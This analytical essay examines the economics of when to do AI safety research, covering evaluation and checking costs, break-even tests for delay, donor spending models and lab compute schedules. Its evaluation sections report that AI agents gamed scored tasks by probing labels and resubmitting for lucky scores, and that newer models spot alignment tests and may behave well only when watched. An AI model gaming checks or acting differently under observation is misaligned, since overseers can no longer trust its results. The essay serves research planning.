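To say that a model can do a day's work, an evaluator has to know which tasks take a person a day. METR has paid programmers to find out. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took them about eight hours, according to Understanding AI. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took contractors eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), so evaluating better models requires new, longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

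The cost of comparing an AI with people rises in proportion to the length of the task. Suppose an evaluator has 50 tasks and pays three people $150 an hour to attempt each one. The total is $180,000 if each task takes eight hours and $4.5 million if each takes 200 hours. METR staff have already used 200-hour tasks in an exercise about future AI.

Finding people for such comparisons is also harder. METR changed the design of its study of programmers mainly because more of them refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, according to Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. In addition, it could not reliably time programmers who ran several agents at once.

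Timing people who do use AI is cheaper and the tasks take less time, but the evaluator has to pay for the test again whenever a new model comes out. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that each test would cost about $10,000 for 50 tasks averaging an hour each, and perhaps ten times that with experts in AI research or cybersecurity.

Some models can detect when they are being tested. In a November 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, AI agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Newer models were better at distinguishing the two kinds, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave well only during the test, so a good result is weaker evidence of alignment than it used to be. Evaluators can build more realistic settings, but this takes more work, and nobody seems to have published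 how much more.

### Checking what AI produces

Checking still takes little time for problems with a clear score. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. But the agents found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to work out the correct label by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score went up. In the later experiment, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. They note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

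AI work that passes an automatic test is often still not good enough. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing code changes that recent AI agents wrote for one benchmark. In October, OpenAI withdrew three AI-written mathematics manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after releasing them, and revised fourteen others. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that scientists who use ChatGPT ask for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needs more expertise.

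Suppose an agent produces a result in an hour for $4, a person needs an hour at $150 to check it, and half of the results are bad. Each good result then costs $308, and $300 of that is checking. Making the agent free would save less than 3 percent. AI can do some of the checking, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but then someone has to establish that the AI checker is reliable.

### A cheaper task and a larger bill

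The falling prices described so far are all for a fixed piece of work. But the amount of work needed to make a lab's newest model safe changes each year, because a more capable model can fail in new ways and needs harder tests. If the cost of a unit of work halves each year while the work needed per model triples, the total cost rises by half each year (3 × ½ = 1.5). After three years, the total is about 3.4 times as large, even though each unit of work costs an eighth of what it did.

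The unit cost also falls more slowly than the price of AI labour because AI labour is only part of the total. Suppose a safety project costs 100 this year, divided as in the table, and the lab repeats the same work next year. The division is invented, but the first three rates come from the figures above.

| Part of the cost | This year | Next year | Assumed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | 40 | 22 | 1.8 times as fast |
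| AI labour | 20 | 0.5 | 40 times cheaper |
| Computing | 20 | 15 | 1.35 times cheaper |
| Checking | 20 | 20 | None |
| Total | 100 | 57.5 | |

AI labour becomes 97.5 percent cheaper, but the whole project becomes only about 42 percent cheaper. The bill for a new model would therefore fall only if it needed less than about 1.7 times as much work as the last one. If it needed three times as much, the bill would rise by about 73 percent.

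Some of these rates are much better supported than others. People have repeatedly measured the price of AI at fixed capability and the performance of chips. The 1.8-fold gain in researchers' speed comes from one pilot and compares two models, so it is not a yearly rate. There seems to be no published series for the cost of checking a safety result, or for how much safety work each new model needs. The amount of work might fall for some problems, since Sonnet 5, using a few thousand examples, came close to matching Anthropic's full alignment training on ten failures. The tripling in the example is an assumption, and whether the bill rises or falls depends on it.

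## When cheaper research later is a reason to wait

A safety project that would cost a lab $100 million today might cost half as much next year if AI agents take over more of the work. If nothing goes wrong in the meantime, the lab will do better to wait, then either spend the savings on something else or buy twice as much research for the same money.

### The case for leaving the work until later

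Later researchers will have cheaper labour. They will also be able to study dangerous systems directly instead of guessing what those systems will be like, and they will know which of today's worries turned out to matter. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. The next models may make it more productive still.

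William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out the general argument for waiting in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), though they accept only part of it. The argument is that if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will have mattered, whereas if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should therefore wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, searching for drug candidates by hand today makes a difference only until then.

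But this argument exempts alignment, because everything else depends on it. Putting off alignment research too requires assuming that AI systems weaker than superintelligence can do it and that people can rely on their results. Automating alignment research was the goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which no longer exists, and is a focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

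The history of alignment research gives some support to waiting. Belrose points out in *AI pause will likely backfire* that researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study before GPT-3 came out in 2020, and worked mostly on theory, with occasional toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of the theoretical work, has since said that its efforts failed. Belrose thinks some of this research may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas.

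Some early work has proved useful, however. Belrose credits reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, with turning hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the method in 2017, having tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. If they had waited for a model worth studying, they would have started at least three years later.

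### A break-even test

Suppose that a research project costs C, that this cost falls at a rate g, and that the interest rate is r. As with any falling price, delay saves (g + r)C a year. Let λ be the hazard rate, here the yearly chance that the danger arrives and the research is needed, and let L be the loss that the finished research would prevent. Delay then costs λL a year on average, so waiting pays only if

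L < (g + r)C/λ

Suppose a project costs $100 million, g is 0.7 (which halves the cost in a year), interest is 5 percent and the hazard rate is 10 percent. Waiting saves $75 million a year at first, so it is worthwhile only if the preventable loss is below $750 million. That limit assumes the lab would still have to do the research after the harm; otherwise, it is $850 million.

L is only the part of the loss that this project would prevent. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the project has a 1 percent chance of averting it, L is $1 billion, and the lab should start now. If L is $250 million, the lab should wait until the cost has fallen to about $33 million, which takes 19 months.

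The limit depends heavily on both rates. For a project that costs $100 million today, waiting pays only if the preventable loss is below these amounts:

| How fast the cost falls | Yearly chance 1% | Yearly chance 10% | Yearly chance 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the price of computing (g = 0.30) | $3.5 billion | $350 million | $117 million |
| 42% a year (g = 0.55) | $6.0 billion | $600 million | $200 million |
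| By half each year (g = 0.70) | $7.5 billion | $750 million | $250 million |
| 40-fold a year (g = 3.7) | $37 billion | $3.7 billion | $1.2 billion |

The second row uses the estimate for a whole safety project, including people's time and checking, and the last row uses the fall in the price of a fixed level of AI capability. Even if the cost of the whole project fell as fast as that price, the lab should wait only about four months before starting if it faced a 10 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion loss.

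Sometimes g is negative, because a lab that postpones the research may have to do more of it for a more capable model. In the earlier example, where the work tripled and the bill rose by 73 percent in a year, delay would add about $50 million a year to the cost after counting the interest saved. Waiting would then not be justified even if it caused no other loss.

A lab that bears only a tenth of the loss compares its $75 million saving with a tenth of the expected harm, so it postpones the project unless the loss to society is at least $7.5 billion. For any loss between $750 million and $7.5 billion, society would want the research now, but the lab has a financial reason to put it off. That range is wider if the disaster could bankrupt the lab.

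Nobody has good measurements of λ or L, so the test can't give a precise starting date, but it can show how confident a lab must be to wait. If the research would prevent a loss of $100 billion, the lab should postpone it only if the yearly chance of needing it is below 0.075 percent.

### Research on the wrong problem

The test assumes that research done today would work on the danger that eventually arrives. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, uses "nearsightedness" to mean our difficulty seeing distant dangers clearly. Someone who spends ten years making a certain kind of AI safer may find that the main danger was elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

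Suppose only one in ten of today's $100 million projects would prove relevant, but all of them would if the lab waited ten years. A useful result today would therefore cost $1 billion on average. That cost falls as research becomes cheaper and as more of it becomes relevant, and the second effect adds 0.23 to g. Delay saves $980 million a year, so with a hazard rate of 10 percent, the limit rises from $750 million to $9.8 billion. This is a much stronger case for waiting, but it still fails if the research could prevent a large catastrophe.

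Ord recommended that people use the early years to work out which direction to take, build their skills and attract others, since an hour spent on recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. When he wrote, the median expert in a survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Much of the nearsightedness has since gone, because researchers can now study models that deceive users or break out of tests. The reasoning he used in 2014 for postponing technical work therefore now largely supports doing it.

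In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), a reply to Ord, Cotton-Barratt argued that not knowing when a danger will come is itself a reason to start early. Only people working now can help if it comes soon, whereas many others will have had time to work on it if it comes late. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of the resources spent on a problem adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it, which is plausible when nobody knows how hard the problem is. On that assumption, an extra $1 million helps ten times as much if total spending will be $100 million as it does if the total will be $1 billion.

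Cotton-Barratt used this to compare research for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with research for one where it arrives in the 50 years after that. The median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late problem would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one.

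A second model assumes that work on a problem attracts more work, so total effort keeps growing exponentially. The result then depends on how much work people have already done on each scenario, and the median estimate was three times as much for the late one. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours work on the late scenario by about 50%.

The medians are weak evidence because the estimates varied so much. The first model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest figures and 153 with everyone's highest. But the early period in these models ends in 2035, and few people would now say that AI is only a fifth as likely to arrive by then as in the following 50 years. If the two were equally likely and the other medians stayed the same, both models would favour the early scenario, the first by a factor of 15 and the second by a factor of 3.

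### Doubt that only work can resolve

A lab may be unsure what research will cost because it doesn't know future prices or how hard the problem is. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) shows with two small examples that these two kinds of uncertainty have opposite effects on the case for waiting.

In the example of uncertain input costs, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next period, with equal chances. Investing now gains $0.20. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, gains 0.5 × $1.20 = $0.60 on average, so the firm should wait.

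In the example of technical uncertainty, a project worth $2.80 needs a first phase costing $1. There is a 50 percent chance that this completes the project and a 50 percent chance that it needs a second phase costing $4. The expected cost of the whole project is $3, more than it is worth. But the firm can stop if the second phase is necessary, so starting is worth 0.5 × $2.80 − $1 = $0.40. The firm would learn nothing by waiting, because it can find out whether the second phase is necessary only by doing the first.

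Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, use the same distinction to explain why American companies cut spending on equipment and buildings sharply in recessions but cut research much less. Uncertainty usually rises in a recession, which is a reason to postpone building a factory but can be a reason to start an experiment. They show that this difference could produce the pattern, but not that it is the only cause.

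Safety research involves both kinds of doubt. Suppose both phases in the second example will cost half as much next year. A lab that does the first phase now and leaves any second phase until next year gains $0.80 on average, ignoring interest. A lab that leaves both until next year gains $1.30, because it saves $0.50 on the first. But the lab that starts now has an even chance of finishing a year earlier, so starting now is better if getting the result a year earlier is worth more than $1.

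Falling costs are thus a better reason to postpone the expensive part of a project than to postpone the small experiment that shows whether that part is necessary. The experiment also has a benefit that this calculation omits. If the experiment shows that a safety problem is much harder than expected, the lab can slow its development of new models while there is still time.

### Projects that take years

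Research protects nobody until it is finished, so the break-even test for a long project should use roughly the hazard rate expected at completion, not today's. Suppose the research takes two years, and the yearly chance of needing it is 2 percent now but will be 20 percent by then. If the lab used today's chance, it would wait if the preventable loss were below $3.75 billion. If it used the later chance, as it should, it would wait only if the loss were below about $375 million.

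Long projects can also reverse the usual effect of uncertainty. Bar-Ilan and Strange showed in 1996 that a firm may invest sooner when the future is less certain, if building takes a long time and the firm can abandon the project along the way. If it waits for good news before it starts, it will still be building when it could have been earning profits. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* reworks their model and finds that uncertainty discourages investment when building takes little time. When building takes long enough, a moderate rise in uncertainty encourages investment, and the longer it takes, the wider the range of uncertainty over which this happens.

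*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* gives a limiting case. If the lag exceeds a certain length and the discount rate is zero, a firm should invest on the same date and at the same scale as it would without uncertainty.

Evidence that a danger is close makes safety research valuable, but a lab that waits for convincing evidence may get it too late to do the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with trying to buy home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door.

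More money or more AI agents cannot always shorten a project. Ord says work has serial depth when each stage needs the results of the one before, as each storey of a skyscraper needs the storey below. He was unsure how much this mattered, since business examples suggested delays of a couple of years at most, but several generations of AI models now come out in that time.

Suppose a project has four such stages, each with three months of thinking and coding followed by a three-month experiment. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes about 13 months instead of 24. A lab that expects to need the results within a year would still get them too late, even if the AI labour cost nothing.

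In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, written in a personal capacity, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic strongly favours automating alignment research because human researchers are too scarce and too slow. But he argues that even if AI does nearly all the work, how much time it has still matters. This is one of his main reasons for wanting companies and governments to be able to slow AI development.

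Carlsmith also doubts that an international slowdown could last for decades, because better algorithms would let a secret project catch up with less computing power. Using an older estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed every eight months, he calculates that a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, it would take about 15 months. Researchers who spent the first six months of a 15-month pause hiring people and building tools would waste much of it, so they would have to do that preparation before the pause.

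Some preparation takes years, and AI may do little to speed it up. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the examples of negotiating treaties, setting up institutions and teaching people what they need to know to make good decisions. A government that wants competent inspectors in AI labs in 2028 can't wait until then to recruit and train them.

### Savings that depend on earlier work

The saving (g + r)C also assumes the cost falls while the lab waits. Chips will get cheaper whether or not anyone studies alignment, but tests, research tools and experienced people come only from earlier safety work. Suppose 0.3 of the yearly rate of 0.7 comes from general progress and 0.4 from safety researchers learning by doing. If every lab waits, g is only 0.3, and in the main example the limit on the preventable loss drops from $750 million to $350 million.

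A small lab could reasonably rely on others to keep working. That is riskier for the few labs with the strongest models, because only they can do some of the research, and each may be hoping another will go first.

Early work can also make AI useful for research sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend collecting good data, defining questions precisely and building software that helps AI work on them. Anthropic's alignment agents could test about 150 methods on each problem within two days only because people had already given them a score to improve.

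AI labour is also worth much less if people can't tell whether its results are right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can't measure the alignment of a very advanced system directly, so they have to study substitutes for it. Mistakes in AI-generated research may be harder to spot than human ones, and in a large body of such research, results that look independent may have hidden connections.

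Suppose that each of three studies has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 percent. If all three rest on the same mistaken assumption, the chance is still 10 percent, and a thousand more studies with that assumption would not lower it. Cheaper research adds safety only if someone has found a way to detect shared mistakes.

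*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that automated alignment research might work if AI companies were far more cautious than they are today. But this research would need early general AI systems that were either already aligned or controlled well enough to do useful work despite being misaligned. Research on how to align or control those systems therefore has to come before they could make research cheaper.

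### Wasted money and permanent harm

In safety research, as in climate policy, both the money spent and some of the harm are irreversible. Climate economists have studied how each kind of irreversibility affects when to act. Charles Kolstad showed in 1996 that the permanence of emissions should affect today's decision only if people might later learn something that made them wish to undo past emissions. Otherwise they could respond to bad news by emitting less from then on.

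In a model Pindyck published in 2000, greater uncertainty was a reason to delay an environmental policy, because adopting the policy committed society to a large cost at once, while a short delay added only a little pollution.

In safety research, these sizes are often reversed. A lab can fund three months of work and then stop, so it needn't commit the whole cost upfront. The harm, however, may come all at once. If someone has copied a dangerous model, or an AI system has escaped its developer's control, doing less afterwards won't repair the damage. Kolstad's condition is therefore met, and Pindyck's reason for delay is much weaker.

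There are exceptions. A lab that moves hundreds of staff to a new research programme can't easily reverse the decision a few months later. Some harms from AI build up slowly and stop when a lab withdraws the model, so a short delay in studying them does little damage.

### What the climate dispute was about

Climate economists also argued about whether future technology was a reason to wait. In 1996 Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds made a case for delay in *Nature*. They compared ways to stabilise atmospheric carbon dioxide at a given level, and found it cheaper to let emissions follow their usual course at first and cut them more steeply later. By then, technology would be better, and many existing power stations would be due for replacement anyway.

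All the routes they compared led to the same final concentration, so they largely assumed away the harm from delay. The equivalent assumption for a lab would be that it always finishes its research before the danger arrives. That removes λL from the break-even test, so waiting is better whenever costs are falling.

Michael Grubb, an energy economist, replied that much of the fall in cost would not happen if everyone waited. Manufacturers learn to make clean technology cheaply by making and selling it, and delay gives companies time to build more long-lived equipment that burns fossil fuels.

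In 2000, Lawrence Goulder and Koshy Mathai compared emission cuts that get cheaper through research with cuts that get cheaper through experience with making them. In their model, if research lowers the cost, the best plan moves some cuts from the present to the future. If experience lowers it, the effect on timing is ambiguous, because future cuts will be cheaper but making cuts today helps to lower their cost.

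The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the decade after 2010, while governments subsidised their use on a large scale. This fits Grubb's view, but research and general improvements in manufacturing also contributed, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the subsidies.

The dispute was about when to cut emissions, and neither side wanted to postpone research. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds said their results were not an argument for doing nothing, and in Goulder and Mathai's model later cuts become cheaper only because someone has done the research. A lab could use similar reasoning to postpone an expensive safeguard, such as having people check everything an AI agent does, until a cheaper substitute exists, but that would be a reason to start looking for the substitute now.

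### Waiting for stronger models

Belrose objects to a pause in AI development partly because it would leave safety researchers with only weak models to study. Researchers improve a system by trying something and correcting what goes wrong. A pause at the level of GPT-4, then the strongest model available, would have interrupted this process, and Belrose thought people could already align GPT-4 quite well. The same argument could justify postponing safety research until better models exist.

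*We're not ready*, written in the same period, takes the opposite view, that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from existing models. This view is easier to defend now, since current models can carry out long projects and have attacked real websites. Carlsmith also thinks any slowdown should leave room for alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. He prefers a series of stages to a single long pause, with developers moving to the next stage only when they meet its safety standard.

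Gan's model gives an idea of how much more productive research on stronger models would have to be to justify waiting for them. It uses the same 18-month scenario as Gan's model of racing labs, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Suppose that a lab can pause once, for a year, and use the computing power from capability research for safety. If safety knowledge keeps its value, each month of a short pause reduces the total hazard by about

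mA − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard from running the current model during the pause. As AI becomes more capable, A shrinks because less of the dangerous period remains, and w usually grows. Both favour an early pause. A late one is better only if m rises enough, or if early knowledge would lose much of its value by the time stronger models arrive. For the year-long pause, Gan calculates:

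| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge still useful by the end | Best time to pause | Risk falls by, if the lab pauses at once | Risk falls by, at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | At once | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | After 2.1 months | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | After 9.2 months | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

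Even if productivity triples, the lab has no reason to wait as long as early knowledge remains useful. If productivity triples and half of that knowledge becomes obsolete, the lab should wait about nine months, but it gains only 3.1 percentage points. A much larger rise in productivity could make waiting more valuable. Nobody has measured how quickly safety knowledge goes out of date.

### Which work can wait

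Most safety programmes mix work that will soon be cheaper with work that has to be done first, so a lab can postpone only some of it. The answers below assume that the lab has no specific reason to expect the danger to arrive before the lab could finish the postponed work.

| Kind of work | Can it wait? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Final tests of a model that doesn't exist yet | Yes, until the model exists | The results depend on the actual model |
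| Large searches for better training methods, where a computer can score the results | Often, for a few months | AI labour is getting cheaper and the search is quick |
| Detailed theory about AI unlike any current system | Mostly, but a few people should keep up their expertise | Much of it may prove irrelevant |
| The expensive later phase of a project | Until a first phase shows that it is necessary | The lab may never need it |
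| Small experiments on a poorly understood problem | No | Only the work shows how hard the problem is |
| Benchmarks and ways to check AI-generated research | No | Cheap AI labour is of little use without them |
| Experiments that must run one after another for months | No | More money later can't buy back the time |
| Training evaluators and agreeing on rules for access to labs | No | People and institutions need years to prepare |
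| Security and monitoring for models already in use | No | The danger is already present |

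## Calculated schedules for safety research, and what labs have committed

A lab that knows which safety work can't wait still has to decide how much of it to do each year. The break-even test doesn't determine that amount, because it applies to one project at a time. Researchers have calculated whole schedules for donors, who can save money for later, and for labs, which divide their computing power among different uses.

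### How fast donors should spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the charitable money committed to AI risk, which the paper estimates at $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on safety research and some on influencing how companies and governments develop AI, and invests the rest.

Research and influence build up over time. Each extra dollar spent in the same year buys less of them, research can go out of date, and influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Together they determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so it starts low, rises steeply in the middle and then levels off. The funder wants to maximise the sum over all years of

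(chance that AGI arrives that year) × (chance of success, given preparedness that year)

The calculation also discounts later years, by 2 percent a year in the standard case, because some other catastrophe might come first. The best schedule depends on when the funder expects AGI and how hard it is to make AGI safe. These are the approximate shares of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

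| Difficulty | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Donors were then spending at most 3 percent a year. If AGI is likely by 2030 and safety is of medium difficulty, the best schedule raises the chance of success by at least 39 percent in relative terms, compared with spending a steady 4 percent a year. If AGI is likely by 2050 and safety is hard, the guaranteed minimum gain is under 2 percent.

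The bottom row varies most because of the S-shaped curve. Suppose a donor's money doubles in nine years. Spending it now gives a 10 percent chance of success, and spending twice as much later gives a 40 percent chance, but only if AGI has not arrived by then. The donor should wait unless the chance of AGI within nine years is above 75 percent. Further up the curve, where spending now gives a 40 percent chance and spending twice as much later gives 55 percent, the donor should wait only if the chance of AGI in that time is below about 27 percent. Saving therefore makes most sense for a donor who has too little money to achieve much today and probably has time to save more.

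In Cook and Corlouer's standard case, the $4 billion gives a 32 percent chance of success. The chance is 9 percent with $400 million and 67 percent with $40 billion, and the richer funder should spend a much larger share of its money each year.

In the model, the possibility of a clear warning shortly before AGI arrives increases the best rate of spending beforehand. This surprised Cook and Corlouer, but last-minute work may achieve more when it can build on earlier work. Holding some money back also helps, since spending a tenth of the money in the last six months raises the chance of success by 36 percent.

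Dickens reached lower figures with a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough. Either quantity could turn out to be several times its median. Everyone dies if the donors haven't paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, but if they have, they can spend their remaining money on other good things.

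If there are even odds of AGI by about 2050, the best spending rate for donors in this model peaks at 3 percent a year. If there are even odds within ten years, the rate stays at its peak of 5 percent for the first decade. If there are even odds only within a century, the best schedule is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year.

The models differ mainly in how they value money left over after AGI. Dickens values it at the logarithm of the amount, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, donors never spend everything. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value and only minimised the chance of extinction. In that version, donors spent a much larger share of their money each decade, and sometimes all of it.

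Dickens also assumes that donors can turn any sum into research instantly, so they lose little by spending late. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder who spends everything in the last year gets poor value for the money. They also expected the pool of money to grow by 20 percent a year at first, slowing to 8.5 percent over ten years. A funder whose capital grows by 20 percent a year can spend 15 percent a year and still get richer. When Cook and Corlouer assumed slower growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above donors' actual rate.

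Cook and Corlouer's assumptions better fit someone who only wants to prevent a disaster. But both models are about donors, and both date from when AGI seemed further away. In Cook and Corlouer's most urgent case, AGI had even odds of arriving by 2030, which is now about four years off. Money saved for later may also be lost. Their essay counted the FTX Foundation among the important funders a few weeks before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

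### Dividing a lab's computing power

A lab can't save chip time for later the way a donor can save money, so it can only choose how to use each hour as it comes. Gan studies this choice for a single lab, using the 18-month scenario from his work on racing. The scenario starts when AI fully automates coding, and computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab devotes half of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

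Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard rate in any month is

(state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Knowledge gained in the first month reduces both kinds of risk in every later month. With safety research at its usual 5 percent share, the lab learns enough each month to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. With a share of s, it learns at this multiple of the usual speed:

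½ + ½√(s/5%)

Half of the usual learning, such as what the lab learns by watching its released models, needs no computing power of its own. The other half depends on computing power, with diminishing returns. Raising safety research's share of the lab's computing power from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it to 100 percent would make learning only 2.7 times as fast as at 5 percent.

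Gan then lets the lab move computing power from customers to safety research. Customers may lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Capability research keeps its half, so every new model still arrives on its usual date.

| How the lab schedules safety research | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
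| Constant share | 14.8% | 58% |
| One change of share | 26% for about a year, then 5% | 52% |
| Up to eleven changes of share | Over a third at first, 5% from about month 15 | 51% |

The last three schedules cost customers the same amount, so better timing alone lowers the risk by nearly seven percentage points. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the best schedule lowers it to 14 percent.

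### Why the lab should do safety work early

Front-loading means doing a larger share of the work early in the available period. In Gan's model, knowledge gained early is more useful because it protects against nearly all of the danger, not just what is left later. Early safety work also takes less value from customers. After a year, one percent of the lab's computing power is four times as many chips, running better models. By Gan's formula for the value of services, customers lose about 2.7 times as much if the lab takes that one percent from them after a year instead of at the start.

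This result needs three assumptions:

- **Customers' losses count equally at every date, apart from a small discount.** If people value extra services less as they become better off, late safety work costs them less than the model implies, and the best schedule may change.
- **The danger ends when the 18 months are over.** If it continues, knowledge gained late is still useful for longer. This weakens the case for early work but, in the basic model, does not reverse it.
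- **Learning depends on safety's share of computing power, not on the amount.** A 5 percent share then teaches the lab no more after a year than at the start, although it has four times as many chips.

The last assumption seems the hardest to defend. If the part of safety research that uses chips grew with the square root of the number of chips instead, growth in computing power would no longer favour early work, though the remaining danger and the improving quality of services still would.

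In this model, safety research can become more productive over time, meaning that the lab learns more from a given share of computing power. Later work would be better only if this productivity grew by about 7 percent a month at the start, which more than doubles it in a year. The required rate then rises as the danger grows. Gan shows that even tripling productivity as capability grows from its starting level to its final one never reverses the result.

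A lab might also want to wait until it knows how productive safety research is. Gan tests this with 13 versions of how safety research could work. In the ten where safety work does not also make models more capable, a constant share chosen in advance comes within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant share for a lab that knows which version is true. The lab would therefore gain little by waiting to find out, as Bernanke's argument implies. Knowing whether safety work also advances capability matters more, because a lab that doesn't know can do nearly six points worse.

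### When capability research should pay

The lab can also move computing power from capability research to safety. New models then arrive later, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each advance but adds months of state risk. On balance, in Gan's scenario, each percentage point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than a point taken from customers.

The cost depends on what happens after the 18 months, when capability research no longer needs its half of the chips. If customers can use them, finishing late deprives customers of a large increase in service. If they can't, a late finish costs them much less. Gan compares how much danger each choice removes for the same loss of services:

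| Where the extra safety compute comes from | Danger removed per unit of services lost |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 0.111 |

The break-even point is where customers could use 63.5 percent of the lab's computing power after the 18 months. If they could use less than that, capability research should also give up some of its share.

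The answer also depends on capability research's share of compute. If that share is already above about 64 percent, a lab loses little time by giving up a point of it, so the compute for extra safety research should come from capability research, however much customers can use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the compute for extra safety research from capability work. This is plausible but not certain, since the 73 percent also includes free users and the company's other internal uses.

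In the basic scenario, where the chips come from matters much less than the timing. Letting the lab also cut capability research lowers the risk by less than one further point. The gain is larger when research starts with more of the chips. It is 8.5 points when research has a 65 percent share and customers can't use any of the freed chips. The gain is also larger, at two to eight points, when customers lose about a third of their services instead of 11.5 percent.

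### Learning first, then repeating the usual path

In a second paper, Gan asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both danger and delay. The hazard rate would have to stay at or below 4.9 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three labs. No level of capability could arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because by then a foreign rival might have caught up.

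In Gan's solution, the lab stops advancing for up to a year and puts every chip into safety research. It then develops its models along the usual path, one step at a time and at the usual speed, up to a year late.

The lab can do this because its computing power keeps growing while it waits. To follow the usual path after a delay of t months, capability research needs only this share of the lab's chips:

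50% × 2^(−t/6)

After 12 months, capability research's share of the chips is 12.5 percent. Because the lab has four times as many chips by then, this is the same number of chips capability research would have used at the start. The other 87.5 percent can go to safety research.

Even with all its chips on safety research, the lab would need 17.2 months to meet the ceiling. Without safety research, just running the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Halving that rate takes at least 2.9 months, and a 57-fold reduction requires 5.8 halvings. The deadline allows 30 months (the usual 18 plus 12), so the lab can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30).

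A lab that spends a full year learning first keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the original full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. They get nothing until month 30, so they lose all the value of the first two years.

Few companies could survive 30 months without customers. Anthropic's compute obligations average about $106 billion a year until 2030, so over that period it would owe about $265 billion, twice its cash and short-term investments.

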